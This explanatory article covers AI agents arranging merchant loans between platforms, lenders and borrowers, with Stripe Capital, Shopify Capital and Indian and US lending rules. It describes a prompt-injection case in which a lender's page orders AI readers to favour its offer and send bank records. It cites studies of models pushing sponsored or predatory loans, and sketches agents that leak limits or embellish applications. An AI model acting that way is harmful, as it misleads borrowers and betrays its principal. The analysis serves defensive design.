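# Trust boundaries and delegated authority when AI agents arrange finance between platforms, lenders and merchants

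## Who is involved, what each wants, and what it means to delegate

Embedded lending means offering credit inside software that a business already uses for something else, such as taking card payments or running an online shop. For example, a shop owner might find a loan offer on the page where she checks her sales. The company behind that page often doesn't lend the money itself. It passes her application to another firm, and the creditor in the contract may be a bank she has never heard of. Stripe Capital is one programme that lets platforms offer loans to the merchants that use them.

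Companies have begun to hand some steps in this chain to AI agents. These programs use a large language model (a system trained to produce text) to plan a task and carry it out by calling other software. An agent can collect sales records, fill in an application, ask several lenders for a price and recommend one. Most of these steps involve a company that did not choose the agent and cannot see its instructions. That company needs to know who authorized the agent to act and within what limits.

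### The parties

The merchant is a business that sells through the platform, and it is the borrower in a merchant loan. It wants money quickly and cheaply, and would rather not share more of its financial records than it has to.

The platform is the company whose software the merchant uses and through which the merchant gets credit. It typically earns a commission when a loan goes through. It also wants the merchant to stay in business, which ought to make it careful, but it receives the commission within the month and may not lose a ruined merchant until the following year.

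The platform's lending partner is a company that supplies, underwrites or services the credit. Underwriting means deciding whether to lend, how much and on what terms. The lending partner wants to make loans that will be repaid, and it wants data to help choose them. The lender of record is the institution that the contract names as creditor, often a bank. One firm can fill both roles. When the roles are split, the lender of record is the creditor of people it has never dealt with and relies on other firms' work.

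The orchestrator is the AI agent that plans the task and calls the systems or agents of several organisations to complete it. It has no financial stake in the loan, but whoever configures it usually does.

### Whose agent is the orchestrator?

*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, defines a principal as the entity that an agent acts for and is accountable to. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software performs the operation.

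In a merchant loan, any of several parties might run the orchestrator. The merchant may bring its own, a general assistant that the owner tells to find $20,000. The platform may run one as a helper inside its software, and the owner who talks to it may well assume it is on her side, although the platform wrote its instructions. A lending partner may run one to gather documents. Several orchestrators can also work at once, each for an independent principal with no authority over the others' agents. *MPAC* calls this a multi-principal setting. If the merchant's agent and the lender's agent then disagree about what the merchant accepted, no one has authority over both to decide, so the parties need an arbiter or a rule they agreed on beforehand.

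The platform's helper is the hardest of these to classify, a problem that predates AI. British car dealers arrange finance for their customers and take a commission from the lender. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, the UK Supreme Court considered whether such a dealer owes the buyer a duty that would let the buyer sue the lender for bribery. On 1 August 2025 the court dismissed the bribery claims, along with claims that the dealers had breached a fiduciary duty (a duty to put another person's interests before one's own). It upheld one claim that the credit relationship was unfair. According to *Supreme Court Ruling in Hopcraft v Wrench and Johnson v FirstRand Bank*, by the law firm Proskauer Rose, the deciding factor was a 55% commission that the buyer knew nothing about. The ruling concerned consumers under British law, so it does not settle the position of a merchant elsewhere, but it does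 show that a middleman can arrange a borrower's credit without being bound to put the borrower first.

### An invented example: borrowing $20,000

The numbers here are fictional. A merchant wants $20,000, and two lenders on its platform are willing to provide it. Each lender pays the platform a commission out of its fee.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Fee the merchant pays | $2,400 | $2,000 |
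| Commission to the platform | $600 | $200 |
| Left for the lender | $1,800 | $1,800 |

Choosing lender A instead of lender B leaves the merchant $400 worse off and the platform $400 better off. Either lender would keep $1,800, so the extra $400 passes through lender A from the merchant to the platform.

Suppose there is an 8% chance that the merchant defaults and the lender loses $10,000, and that the fee is earned in full either way. Lender A then expects to lose 0.08 × $10,000 = $800, which leaves it with $1,000 before the cost of funding the loan. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $2,000 and lender A ends up $200 short. It breaks even at 18%. The platform earns $600 in each case.

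A lender might try to fix this by taking the commission back when a loan fails. With a 20% risk of failure, the platform would still expect to keep 80% of $600, or $480, so it would gain from every approval. The platform would have to bear part of the loss before it stopped gaining from this loan. A 30% share of the expected $2,000 loss would cancel the $600 exactly.

### Three conflicts in one loan

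If the platform runs the orchestrator, a line in its instructions about favouring certain partners may be enough to bias which lender it recommends, without anyone telling it to lie. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on flight bookings in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They gave 23 language models the role of a booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour airlines that paid its owner a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. In a separate test where the sponsors offered predatory loans, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recommended them in 71% of cases.

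Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones. The OpenAI pair promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. For flights, asking first for a neutral comparison table cut the ten open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. A merchant could ask for the same kind of table, but it would have to know to ask, and the table would have to include every fee. Maier and colleagues do not think better-informed users or price-comparison sites would limit the payday-loan result. A $400 difference between two loan fees is also much easier to overlook than a flight at double the price.

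Bringing one's own agent helps less than one would hope. *CAVEAT* (2026) simulates a shop where the agent buys for the shopper and only the page layout favours certain products. With sponsored placement alone, the recent model GPT-5.6 Sol, in its "low" setting, chose the best product in 63.3% of purchases, down from 100%.

The second conflict is over how favourably the orchestrator presents the application. This time the merchant and the platform both want approval, while the lender wants an accurate picture. An orchestrator that writes the summary can pick the best twelve months, call a fall in sales seasonal and leave out a dispute over refunds, all without writing anything false. If the summary leads lender A to estimate the risk of default at 8% when it is 20%, the lender expects to make $1,000 on a loan that will lose it $200 on average. Approval may also hurt the merchant, since a business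 with a 20% chance of default may be worse off for having borrowed.

Economists call it moral hazard when a principal cannot observe what the agent does after delegation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, along with the term "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. A lender that relies on another party's orchestrator to collect and summarise documents has delegated part of its underwriting, whether or not it recognises this.

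Lenders ask for a lot of data because more records can improve their estimate of the risk. The merchant wants to disclose just enough to get a good price. The platform may prefer to send the merchant's file to many lenders, because each one is another chance of a commission. A lender that loses the business may still hold a copy of the merchant's accounts.

Some of what the orchestrator knows could weaken the merchant's bargaining position if lenders learned it. If lender B learns that the merchant needs the money by Friday and would pay $2,400, it has little reason to quote $2,000. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, treat leaking a principal's private limits to the other side as a failure of loyalty. They rightly count refusing legitimate requests as a failure too, since lenders will not make a loan if the orchestrator tells them nothing.

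### One agent, several paymasters

Economists call the general form of this problem common agency. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who separately offer rewards to a single agent whose action they cannot see, such as a broker who serves several clients. The agent responds only to the sum of the rewards. The principals end up paying as little as possible for whatever the agent does, but the result is generally worse than they could have achieved by acting together, unless being unable to see the action would have caused them no loss anyway. Free riding is part of the reason, because with J principals, each weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of inducing it. In the loan example, the common agent is best read as the platform, because the commissions go to the company and not to its software. The merchant adds nothing to the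 sum of the rewards, so its $400 does not affect the choice.

### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Conflicting interests would matter less if every party could see what the orchestrator was allowed to do, but that requires a shared vocabulary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within bounds, provides one. Authority is everything a principal may access and bring about. A permission is one specific operation that a policy allows. A grant hands part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

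In the example, the merchant has authority over its sales records and its signature. It might authorize the orchestrator, until Friday, to seek quotes for up to $20,000 from lenders A and B and to show them twelve months of sales. This grant includes permission to read the sales report but not to sign the contract, which needs the owner's approval. The orchestrator may well have a working connection to lender A's application system, but that connection shows only what the agent can do, not what the merchant has authorized it to do.

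A grant also limits how the agent may carry out the task. Zhou and Zhang write this condition as A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the permissions A required by a plan π must all lie within the grant G. Suppose the merchant could get a quote equally well with monthly sales totals or a live feed from its bank account. A plan that uses the feed is wrong even if it needs every permission it requests, because the sales totals would be enough. If no plan fits the grant, the orchestrator should ask for a broader one.

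It helps to separate three questions: who is acting, what it may do, and where the data it reads may go. Lender B can be certain that a message came from the merchant's orchestrator and still not know whether the orchestrator may accept an offer. An orchestrator that may read a tax return does not automatically have permission to forward it.

### Why permission stops at the boundary

A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes between parties and the receiver must check it before relying on it. The loan crosses several such boundaries as data moves from the platform's records to the orchestrator, then to the lending partner and the lender of record, and as an offer comes back. Zhou and Zhang hold that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

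One reason is that different parties own the permissions. The merchant can let an agent read its sales records, but only the lender can authorise the release of its own money.

Limits can also be lost as permission passes between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential (a digital pass that other software checks) that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly, but nothing prevents the agent from writing to Bob. In the same way, a merchant's "show lender B twelve months of sales for one quote" can become "may read sales data". Each system in the chain then does its own check correctly, but none enforces the merchant's original limits.

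Agents can each stay within their limits and still borrow too much between them. If the orchestrator splits the job between two helper agents and each may borrow $20,000, both can succeed, and the merchant owes $40,000. The merchant can also end up with two loans if an agent repeats a request after a timeout and the first application had gone through. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving the amount in a single indivisible step before any agent acts, and keeping one identifier across all attempts. They concede that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, so that the second attempt no longer matches the first. Using two separate lenders would add to the difficulty, because neither can see the merchant's total borrowing from its own records.

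### Prompt injection

Everything so far assumes that the orchestrator follows its principal's instructions. But a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can treat that material as instructions. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose lender A's offer page contains a sentence instructing any AI reader to recommend this offer and send over the applicant's full bank history. An orchestrator that follows this instruction changes its recommendation and discloses private records, although lender A has no power to authorise either action.

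Zhou and Zhang's answer in principle is that information may influence a decision without granting authority. Lender A's page is good evidence of its fee but not of what the merchant approved. Restricting the form of what an outsider can write is also not enough. Suppose a system lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the merchant has approved the loan. A one-word answer can't contain a hidden command, but a "yes" from a source with no right to give it could still commit the merchant to $20,000 of debt.

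## Stripe Capital: a merchant loan offered through a platform

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses. Many of these businesses use Stripe through a platform, such as an app that barbers use to take bookings. Stripe runs its Capital programme for platforms in six countries. In the United States, the lender of record is Celtic Bank or Lead Bank. Another company, YouLend, provides merchant cash advances, paying the merchant now in exchange for a share of future sales.

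Stripe illustrates the programme with an offer of $20,000 for a flat fee of $2,000, the same price as lender B's in the invented example. The merchant repays with 15% of each sale. The steps below assume the offer is a US loan from Celtic Bank. The contract terms come from a real loan agreement from Stripe (2025), under which Celtic Bank lent $123,400 to RoboCent, a Virginia company. A Stripe subsidiary services that loan.

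### From prequalification to payout

Stripe decides which merchants get an offer. Its software reviews merchants' payment records every day to identify merchants likely to qualify, a step called prequalification. A merchant needs at least three months of payments through Stripe, $5,000 of sales a year and an average of $1,000 a month. Stripe and its partners also look at growth, steadiness, the number of customers and how often customers dispute a charge. At this stage, the platform does nothing and no one has money at risk.

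An agent can do little to persuade Stripe that a merchant is eligible, because Stripe does not review eligibility by hand and will not open a separate review when someone sends extra documents. An orchestrator would gain nothing by selecting the merchant's best twelve months, because Stripe already has records of all the sales it processed. Stripe has to trust others more for sales made elsewhere, which a platform can import to help a merchant qualify.

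Stripe then creates an offer, which usually lasts 30 days, and the platform delivers it. Software can do much of this work. In Stripe's developer guide, *Build a custom Capital program*, the platform's server receives notice of the offer, emails the merchant with a copy to Stripe, and marks the offer as delivered. When the merchant follows the link, the platform checks her login and requests a new URL for the application page. In Stripe's sample, that URL expires after five minutes.

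The merchant decides whether to apply and can ask for less than the maximum. The merchant must accept the offer on a page hosted by Stripe or in a prebuilt Stripe component inside the platform. The applicant must be an adult who represents, controls or directs the business and owns at least a quarter of it. Under the RoboCent agreement, the merchant also promises that the signer has authority to bind the business. This promise matters because a login doesn't show whether the owner, an employee or a program is using the account.

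Stripe marks an offer "accepted" when the merchant submits her application, before anyone has approved it. An agent could easily misread this status as approval. If it tells the merchant that her loan has been accepted, she may order stock counting on money she never receives.

Stripe reviews the application and may ask the merchant directly for bank statements or proof of identity. The decision is formally the bank's, as the RoboCent agreement refers to the bank approving the application. But according to Stripe's developer reference page *The Financing offer object*, Capital's servicing team rejects applications. Stripe's staff most likely apply criteria the bank has agreed to, although neither document explains how much discretion the staff have. A refusal is final, and the merchant receives a notice explaining it.

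If the loan is approved, Stripe pays the merchant within one or two business days, and from then on the lender has money at risk. The merchant can cancel only within 48 hours of applying. WooCommerce's *WooPayments*, a help page from another platform that offers Stripe's loans, tells merchants to expect a decision within about four business days, so the 48 hours may be over before the money arrives. Cancelling also works only if Stripe can take the loan amount back from the merchant's account, so if an agent has already spent the $20,000 on stock, the merchant probably can't undo the loan.

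### Repayment from sales

Stripe collects repayment by withholding 15% of each sale. At that rate, the merchant needs $22,000 / 0.15 = $146,667 of sales to repay the $22,000. The fee is $2,000 however quickly or slowly the merchant repays.

The merchant must also make a minimum payment every 60 days. RoboCent's minimum was $15,150.78, which is one ninth of its total debt. The same fraction of $22,000 is $2,444, and the merchant would need about $16,300 of sales in 60 days to cover it. If she sells only $12,000, Stripe withholds $1,800 and debits the remaining $644 from her bank account. If that debit fails, Stripe may try twice more, and it can also recover the money from later sales.

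This is delegated authority with fairly clear limits. The merchant has authorised Stripe to take a set percentage and a set minimum until she has paid a set total, and ordinary code can calculate the payments. The limits become much looser if she defaults, because Stripe and the bank may then raise the percentage or demand the whole balance at once. They may also declare a default because they consider her an unacceptable financial or reputational risk, even if she has made every payment.

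In the United States, a second loan first pays off the old one, so the merchant receives less cash than she borrows. If she still owes $4,400 and borrows another $20,000, she would receive $15,600 but owe the fee on the full $20,000. Stripe can discount part of the old fee. An assistant that announced "$20,000 available" would mislead her about how much cash she would get.

With a cash advance, YouLend instead gets paid more slowly if sales fall, with no minimum payment and no bank debit to make up the difference. But Stripe's *Capital marketing guidelines for merchant cash advances* tells platforms that a business's owners give personal guarantees for an advance but not for a loan. The merchant cannot choose which of the two she is offered.

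### Who loses if the merchant fails

The platform does not bear the credit risk, at least when merchants get their offers through Stripe's own dashboard. Stripe tells these platforms that Stripe Capital absorbs all of it. But Stripe Capital is a programme and the creditor is Celtic Bank, so this does not quite identify who loses the money. The bank and Stripe may also transfer their rights, including to investors. Stripe keeps a register of who owns each loan, so the first loss presumably falls on the owner listed there. How Stripe and the bank divide losses would depend on their contract. For a cash advance, YouLend takes the risk that the merchant's sales stop.

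Platforms can earn a share of the revenue, and Stripe uses a loan's payout as the event for reporting that share. This resembles the incentive in the invented example, where the platform earns its commission whether or not the merchant repays.

Stripe encourages platforms to promote the offers. Stripe's *How platforms can grow their Capital financing program* reports that 70% of the businesses that accepted finance had not been looking for it. When theCut, a platform for barbers, emailed its first offers, 167 barbers accepted a total of $788,000 within a day, an average of about $4,700 each. Some accepted within minutes. A person may have approved every one of those loans, but anyone who accepted that quickly probably didn't read a contract as long as RoboCent's, which runs to 13 pages.

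Stripe also reports that businesses that take the finance increase their revenue on Stripe by 27 percentage points more than businesses that do not. This is weak evidence that the loans help, because Stripe favours growing businesses when it makes offers, and these would probably grow faster even without the loans.

### What the platform may say

Stripe's *Marketing your Capital program* requires a platform to submit all customer-facing material about Capital for review before publishing it, and again after any change, however small. A review normally takes five to seven business days, and approval in one country does not count in another. Stripe's *Managing customer support* lists the approvers as Stripe's product legal team, its compliance team and the banking partner. Adyen, another payments company with a lending programme, also reviews its platforms' materials and repeats the review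 every year.

Stripe gives platforms lists of words to use and avoid. A platform may write "prequalified" but not "preapproved", which stops it from presenting an offer as a promise. It should write "financing" instead of "loans" and "pay" instead of "repay", because the same text may have to cover cash advances, which Stripe does not treat as debt.

It may not describe the cost as an interest rate or an APR (annual percentage rate, the usual measure for comparing loans), since the fee is flat and nobody knows in advance how fast the merchant will repay. But she can't sensibly compare the offer with a bank loan until someone works out an annual rate. If she repays $22,000 in equal monthly instalments over six months, the $2,000 fee is equivalent to interest of about 34% a year. Over 18 months, it is about 12%.

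In its guidance on landing pages and blog posts, Stripe also forbids direct comparisons with competitors. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table made language models much less likely to recommend a sponsored flight. If Stripe also applies this ban to chat, a platform's assistant would not be allowed to give such a table to a merchant who asks for one.

Even a page written in advance can depart from the lists. In a disclosure dated June 2026, Check Cherry (2026), a platform that offers Stripe's financing, describes it as "powered by Stripe Capital" and refers to repayment, both of which Stripe's list prohibits. The page also names only Celtic Bank as the issuer of US loans, while Stripe's current disclaimer adds Lead Bank. Stripe may have approved the page or changed its rules afterwards. Either way, a chatbot that learned its wording from existing platforms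 would pick up phrases that Stripe now prohibits.

Stripe's guidance is contradictory about whether its template support responses are pre-approved. Stripe tells support teams that it can give them pre-approved responses to common questions. But in its marketing guide, Stripe includes support responses among its templates and says that the templates are not pre-approved and that platforms must submit them even if they change nothing. A platform would be wise to submit the responses or get written confirmation from Stripe that it doesn't have to.

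### A chatbot that writes its own explanation

Stripe's rules on wording do not mention chatbots, so what follows is inference. When a language model writes an answer about an offer, it produces new customer-facing text. Taken literally, the rules would require Stripe to approve each answer before the merchant sees it, so she would wait a week for every reply, including replies to follow-up questions.

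Stripe could instead examine the chatbot's instructions and a sample of its answers, then approve the whole system, but its guides don't describe a procedure for this. The sample would also be weaker evidence than an approved email, because a model can give a good answer in the test and a misleading one to a merchant who words the question differently.

A safer design would use the model only to work out what the merchant is asking. The reply would use approved text, with ordinary code filling in the amount, fee and percentage from Stripe's records. Stripe's own offer emails already work this way, inserting each merchant's figures into mostly fixed wording.

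Suppose the merchant asks what happens in a slow month. The code first checks whether she has a loan or a cash advance. If she has a loan, the reply covers the minimum payment and the possible debit. An advance has neither, so the reply must not mention them. A model that mixed up the two could leave a borrower unprepared for a debit of $644. Worse, it could tell an owner who is about to take an advance that there is no personal guarantee.

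Stripe's records are not always enough to identify who is providing the money. The field that tells the platform which disclaimer to show has US values for Celtic Bank loans and YouLend advances, but none for Lead Bank. An assistant that used this field to answer "who is lending me the money?" could name the wrong bank, so it should take the lender's name from the contract. Similarly, Stripe's suggested wording for advances includes the phrase "receivables purchased by Stripe", although the buyer is YouLend.

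Complaints and questions about an existing loan should go to Stripe, which handles first-line support in the United States. Stripe's *Regulatory compliance guidelines* counts any expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint and requires the platform to report every complaint about Capital. It lists some words that may signal a complaint, including "unfair", "predatory" and "sue". A simple word filter would catch those but miss "why did you take money out twice?" A language model is well suited to spotting complaints, since a false alarm only sends Stripe an unnecessary message. The platform must also keep its marketing material and complaint records, presumably including the chats, for at least five years.

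The platform may lose nothing when a borrower defaults, but Stripe warns that breaking the marketing rules can lead to fines. A misleading answer from the platform's chatbot is therefore one of the few ways a Capital loan could cost the platform money.

### Shopify Capital

Shopify provides software for running online shops and lends to the merchants that use it, so it is both the platform and the lending partner. It uses a machine-learning model to find merchants who may qualify, and its Capital team then reviews their applications. WebBank issues all the US loans and is the lender of record.

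Applicants for ordinary Capital funding apply as the authorised representative responsible for the Shopify account. Shopify requires applicants for its larger Term Loans, which start at $1 million in most states, to be store owners. An agent using an employee's login should therefore be unable to apply for a Term Loan, but Shopify might not be able to distinguish an agent using the owner's login from the owner.

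Shopify also collects a percentage of daily sales, over at most 18 months, with two minimum payments. RoboCent's loan from Celtic Bank had the same maximum length but required a minimum payment every 60 days. A bad season would therefore be more likely to trigger a debit under RoboCent's terms.

deBanked's *Shopify Capital Finishes 2025 With $4.2B in MCAs and Business Loans* (2026), a trade publication article, reports that Shopify Capital provided $4.2 billion in loans and cash advances in 2025, up $1.2 billion from the year before. At the end of 2025, 91.9% of the deals were current (not behind on payments), compared with 93.7% a year earlier, so the share that was not current rose from 6.3% to 8.1%. This isn't a loss rate, because some of those merchants will catch up. The share rose even though rapid growth usually lowers it, since new borrowers have had little time to fall behind.

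### What an agent could do

Stripe's *Financing Offer* API reference lists three operations, which let other companies' software retrieve one offer, list all offers, or mark an offer as delivered. None of them can accept an offer or change its terms. The same limit would apply to any agent toolkit or MCP server (a standard connector between language models and other software) that relies on these operations. Shopify's instructions for applying to Shopify Capital include no role for Sidekick, its AI assistant for merchants.

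An agent that controls a web browser is harder to stop. It can use the owner's login to open the application page and submit the application as she would. Stripe's guide for developers describes no check that would distinguish the agent from the owner, so a completed application doesn't prove that a person read the offer.

The table lists who is responsible for each step in a US Stripe loan. The middle column comes from Stripe's documents. The last column covers an agent run by the platform or the merchant, and is inference except where marked.

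| Action | Who is responsible | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find offers | Stripe creates them, and the platform can retrieve them | Execute within limits: read this merchant's offers (documented) |
| Share sales data | Stripe holds the sales it processed; the merchant can link a bank account; the platform can import other sales | Execute within limits, once the merchant has chosen which records to share |
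| Explain terms | Stripe and its banking partner approve the text that the platform shows | Prepare: choose approved text and let code fill in the figures |
| Submit the application | The merchant's representative | Prepare: create the link (documented) and list the information she will need |
| Accept the offer | The merchant's representative, on Stripe's page or component, as part of applying | Pass to that person |
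| Approve the loan | Celtic Bank, with Stripe reviewing the application | Pass to Stripe, and report the status correctly |
| Pay out | Stripe | Track the payment (documented), with no power to trigger it |
| Change repayment | The merchant may pay early; Stripe and its partners decide on easier terms | Prepare a request for help; make an extra payment only within a limit the merchant has set |
| Send a decline notice | Stripe sends the merchant the reason | Pass questions to Stripe, without inventing a reason |
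| Collect | Stripe's servicing company, for the bank | Warn the merchant of a likely shortfall; pass hardship cases to a person at Stripe |

Stripe or the bank could use their own agents for approval and collection. They would then be delegating their own authority, subject to legal duties that the next section covers.

Agents that have nothing to do with finance can also put a merchant in default. While its loan was outstanding, RoboCent had to keep its sales from moving to another payment processor, and it needed the bank's written consent before it reduced its range of products or closed a sales channel. An agent told to cut card fees might move sales to a cheaper processor, and another told to tidy up the shop might drop slow-selling products. Either could cause a default while staying within the permissions the merchant gave it. To prevent this, she would have to copy the loan's restrictions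 into the instructions of every agent that runs part of her business.

She might want an AI assistant to find those restrictions in the contract. But under the RoboCent agreement, the merchant may not disclose the contract without the bank's written consent. The agreement has no exception for AI services, so uploading it to an outside assistant could be a breach.

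## Rules on lending through a partner in India and the United States

Stripe's contracts specify which company carries out each step of a merchant loan, but a contract can't relieve a bank of its duties under public law. India's rules on lending through a partner are more specific than those in the United States, and include one for apps that compare several lenders. The United States relies on general guidance to banks and a regulation on how lenders must explain a refusal.

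### In India, the bank answers for its partner

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2025), sets the rules for commercial banks, including those on digital lending, in its *Credit Facilities Directions*, last updated on 1 October 2026. In May 2025, its *Digital Lending Directions* combined circulars issued between 2020 and 2023 with new rules, including one for platforms that work with several lenders. That November, the Reserve Bank of India sorted its rulebook into separate directions for 11 types of institution and withdrew 9,445 older circulars, presumably including the May text. Banks kept almost the same digital lending rules, and non-bank lenders got a parallel chapter.

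A "lending service provider" is a company that handles part of a digital loan on a bank's behalf, for example by finding customers, helping with underwriting or collecting repayments. It acts as the bank's agent in the older, legal sense of the word. A platform that brings merchants to a bank under contract is a lending service provider, and any AI agent it runs is part of how it does that work.

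Under paragraph 6, the bank remains "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions" of the provider. If the platform's orchestrator quotes a merchant $2,000 for a $2,400 fee, the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that the platform wrote the orchestrator's instructions. The bank must check the platform's technical ability, privacy policies and past conduct before signing a contract with it, and review its conduct periodically afterwards. If a complaint gets no reply within 30 days, the merchant can take it to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman scheme.

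The bank is responsible only for companies it has engaged. A merchant's own AI assistant is not the bank's agent, so paragraph 6 does not make the bank responsible if that assistant misquotes the fee. The merchant might see no difference between this assistant and one that acts for the bank.

### Which merchant loans count

The Reserve Bank defines digital lending as a remote and automated process that relies largely on digital technology, from finding customers to collecting repayments. The definition isn't limited to consumer loans, so it covers a loan that a bank makes to a merchant through an app, though it probably excludes loans that a branch manager assesses by hand.

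The directions also require banks to report short-term credit and deferred payments offered over a merchant platform to credit bureaus. A company that only processes payments is exempt from the directions, but it loses the exemption if it also acts as a lending service provider. An Indian payment company that arranged loans for a partner bank would therefore have to comply. Instalment plans on credit cards come under separate rules.

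Some provisions fit a sole trader better than a company. A bank must record at least the borrower's age, occupation and income before it lends, but a company has no occupation to record. Several of the data rules protect "personal information", a term that covers a sole trader's bank statements more clearly than a company's sales ledger.

### Where the money and the data may go

In India, a bank must pay the loan straight into the borrower's bank account, or into a supplier's account if the loan is for a specific purchase. The borrower must repay straight into the bank's account. No third party may control the flow of money between them, even indirectly. This keeps the platform from becoming an intermediary like Synapse in the United States, whose records did not match the banks'.

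A loan on Stripe's model would be hard to fit within these conditions. If an Indian platform withheld a share of each sale for a partner bank, repayments would pass through the platform, which paragraph 10 appears to forbid. The merchant could let the bank debit her account instead, but she might spend the money first. An orchestrator that could start or redirect these transfers would probably also give the platform indirect control.

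The bank pays the platform's commission and must not let the platform charge the borrower separately. The bank can still recover the commission from the merchant through its own fee, as lender A does in the invented example.

The borrower also gets a cooling-off period of at least one day, when she can cancel the loan by repaying the principal and the cost for the time she had it, though the bank may keep a reasonable processing fee. The period gives her some protection if an agent chose the wrong loan, as long as the agent hasn't already spent the money. The bank must also send signed copies of the main documents to her registered email address or phone, so she has a record that did not come from the agent.

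The platform may collect only the data it needs, and only with the borrower's explicit consent, which the bank must be able to prove. The borrower can later withdraw consent or restrict who sees her data. The platform may store only basic personal details such as her name, address and contact information.

AI agents often keep logs of what they have read so that developers can trace mistakes. If a platform's log includes a sole trader's bank statements, the platform is storing more than it is allowed to keep. The bank could hold the log instead, which would also give the bank evidence of what the agent did. Another rule requires lenders and their partners to store data in India and to delete any copy on a foreign server within 24 hours of processing. A platform that sends applications to a language model hosted abroad would need its AI supplier to delete them within that time.

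### How much of the loss a platform may carry

A platform can promise to cover part of the bank's losses if borrowers default. India otherwise prohibits such guarantees as a form of securitisation, but it made an exception for digital lending in 2023, according to an amendment for non-bank lenders (Reserve Bank of India, 2026).

The platform's guarantee may not exceed 5% of the money lent from a fixed group of loans. In the Reserve Bank's example, a bank has lent ₹200 million from such a group, so the cap is ₹10 million. When loans worth ₹20 million default, the platform pays ₹10 million and the guarantee is used up. It isn't restored even if the bank later recovers some of the money.

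In the invented example, the platform stopped gaining from a risky loan once it bore 30% of the expected loss. The Indian cap allows a share that large. Suppose 100 merchants borrow $20,000 each and 20 of them default, each costing the lender $10,000. The platform's 30% share of the $200,000 in losses is $60,000, which equals its commissions at $600 a loan. The cap on $2 million of loans is $100,000.

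Under the cap, the bank bears at least half of the losses in this example, so it still has a reason to check the applications. The Reserve Bank separately forbids banks from treating a guarantee as a substitute for assessing borrowers. But banks don't have to ask for a guarantee, so a platform in India can still earn commissions without sharing any losses.

### An orchestrator that ranks two offers

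Since 1 November 2025, platforms that work with several lenders have had to show borrowers every offer that matches their request. For each offer, the platform must give the lender's name, the amount, the term, the APR, the monthly repayment and any penalty charges, with a link to a standard summary of the terms. It must also name the lenders that did not match. The platform can choose its own matching method, but it must treat similar borrowers consistently and document any change to the method. Each lender must ensure that the platform complies.

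If the two $20,000 offers in the invented example are repaid in 12 equal monthly instalments, lender A's $2,400 fee is equivalent to an APR of about 21.5%, with repayments of $1,867 a month. Lender B's $2,000 fee is equivalent to about 18%, with repayments of $1,833. If the platform runs the orchestrator, it has to show the borrower both offers, not just lender A's.

An Indian platform with several lenders has to give merchants a comparison without being asked, much like the neutral table that Maier and colleagues had to request from their language models. Stripe bans this kind of comparison from landing pages.

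The platform may not push one lender's product, whether openly or through misleading design. An instruction to favour lender A because it pays the higher commission would break this rule. The platform may still rank the offers by a measure it has published in advance, such as APR, which would put lender B first. But the directions don't list the acceptable measures, so a platform might announce that it ranks by commission, or by a "match score" that includes commission. The separate requirement to be unbiased ought to rule this out, but its wording is open to argument. Paragraph 7 also doesn't require the platform to show the commission next to each offer.

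If a language model ranks the offers, the platform will find it hard to show that it treats similar merchants consistently. The model might rank the same two offers differently for two merchants because one described her shop in more detail. An update by the AI supplier could also change the ranking without any decision by the platform. The platform would be safer letting ordinary code sort the offers by APR and using the model only to explain them. Even then, the explanation could break the rule because it also appears in the app, for example if a correct table is followed by "most owners like you choose lender A".

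The merchant's own assistant has no such duty. It could read the platform's full list and report only one offer.

### What a US bank stays responsible for

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In June 2023 they issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. Under this guidance, a bank that has another company do work for it remains responsible for operating safely and obeying the law, including consumer protection law, just as if it did the work itself.

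The guidance applies to any business arrangement between a bank and another company, with or without a contract. It covers planning, checking the partner, negotiating the contract, monitoring the relationship and ending it. The agencies expect more care when the partner does something critical. A bank should also consider its partner's subcontractors. If a platform's orchestrator runs on another company's language model, the bank may have to ask about a supplier it has never dealt with.

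The US guidance is much less specific than the Indian directions and does not have the force of law. It does not ban repayments through a partner or regulate how offers are ranked. Celtic Bank can therefore let Stripe collect from merchants' sales, as long as the bank manages the risk. Lender A could also pay a higher commission to be ranked first, although laws on misleading conduct might apply.

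### Explaining a refusal

US law is more precise about what a lender must tell a merchant it turns down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets the detailed rules. According to the Federal Reserve's copy of the official commentary, both apply to commercial as well as personal credit. The term "creditor" can include companies other than the one the borrower first owes, so a lending partner that helps decide applications may have duties of its own.

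*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, divides business applicants by revenue. If the merchant had revenue of $1 million or less in the previous year, the lender must notify her, orally or in writing, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. A larger business is entitled to notice only within a "reasonable time", and to written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

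A lender may rely on what the applicant says about her revenue. An agent that rounds $980,000 up to "over a million" to impress a lender could therefore weaken the merchant's rights to an explanation.

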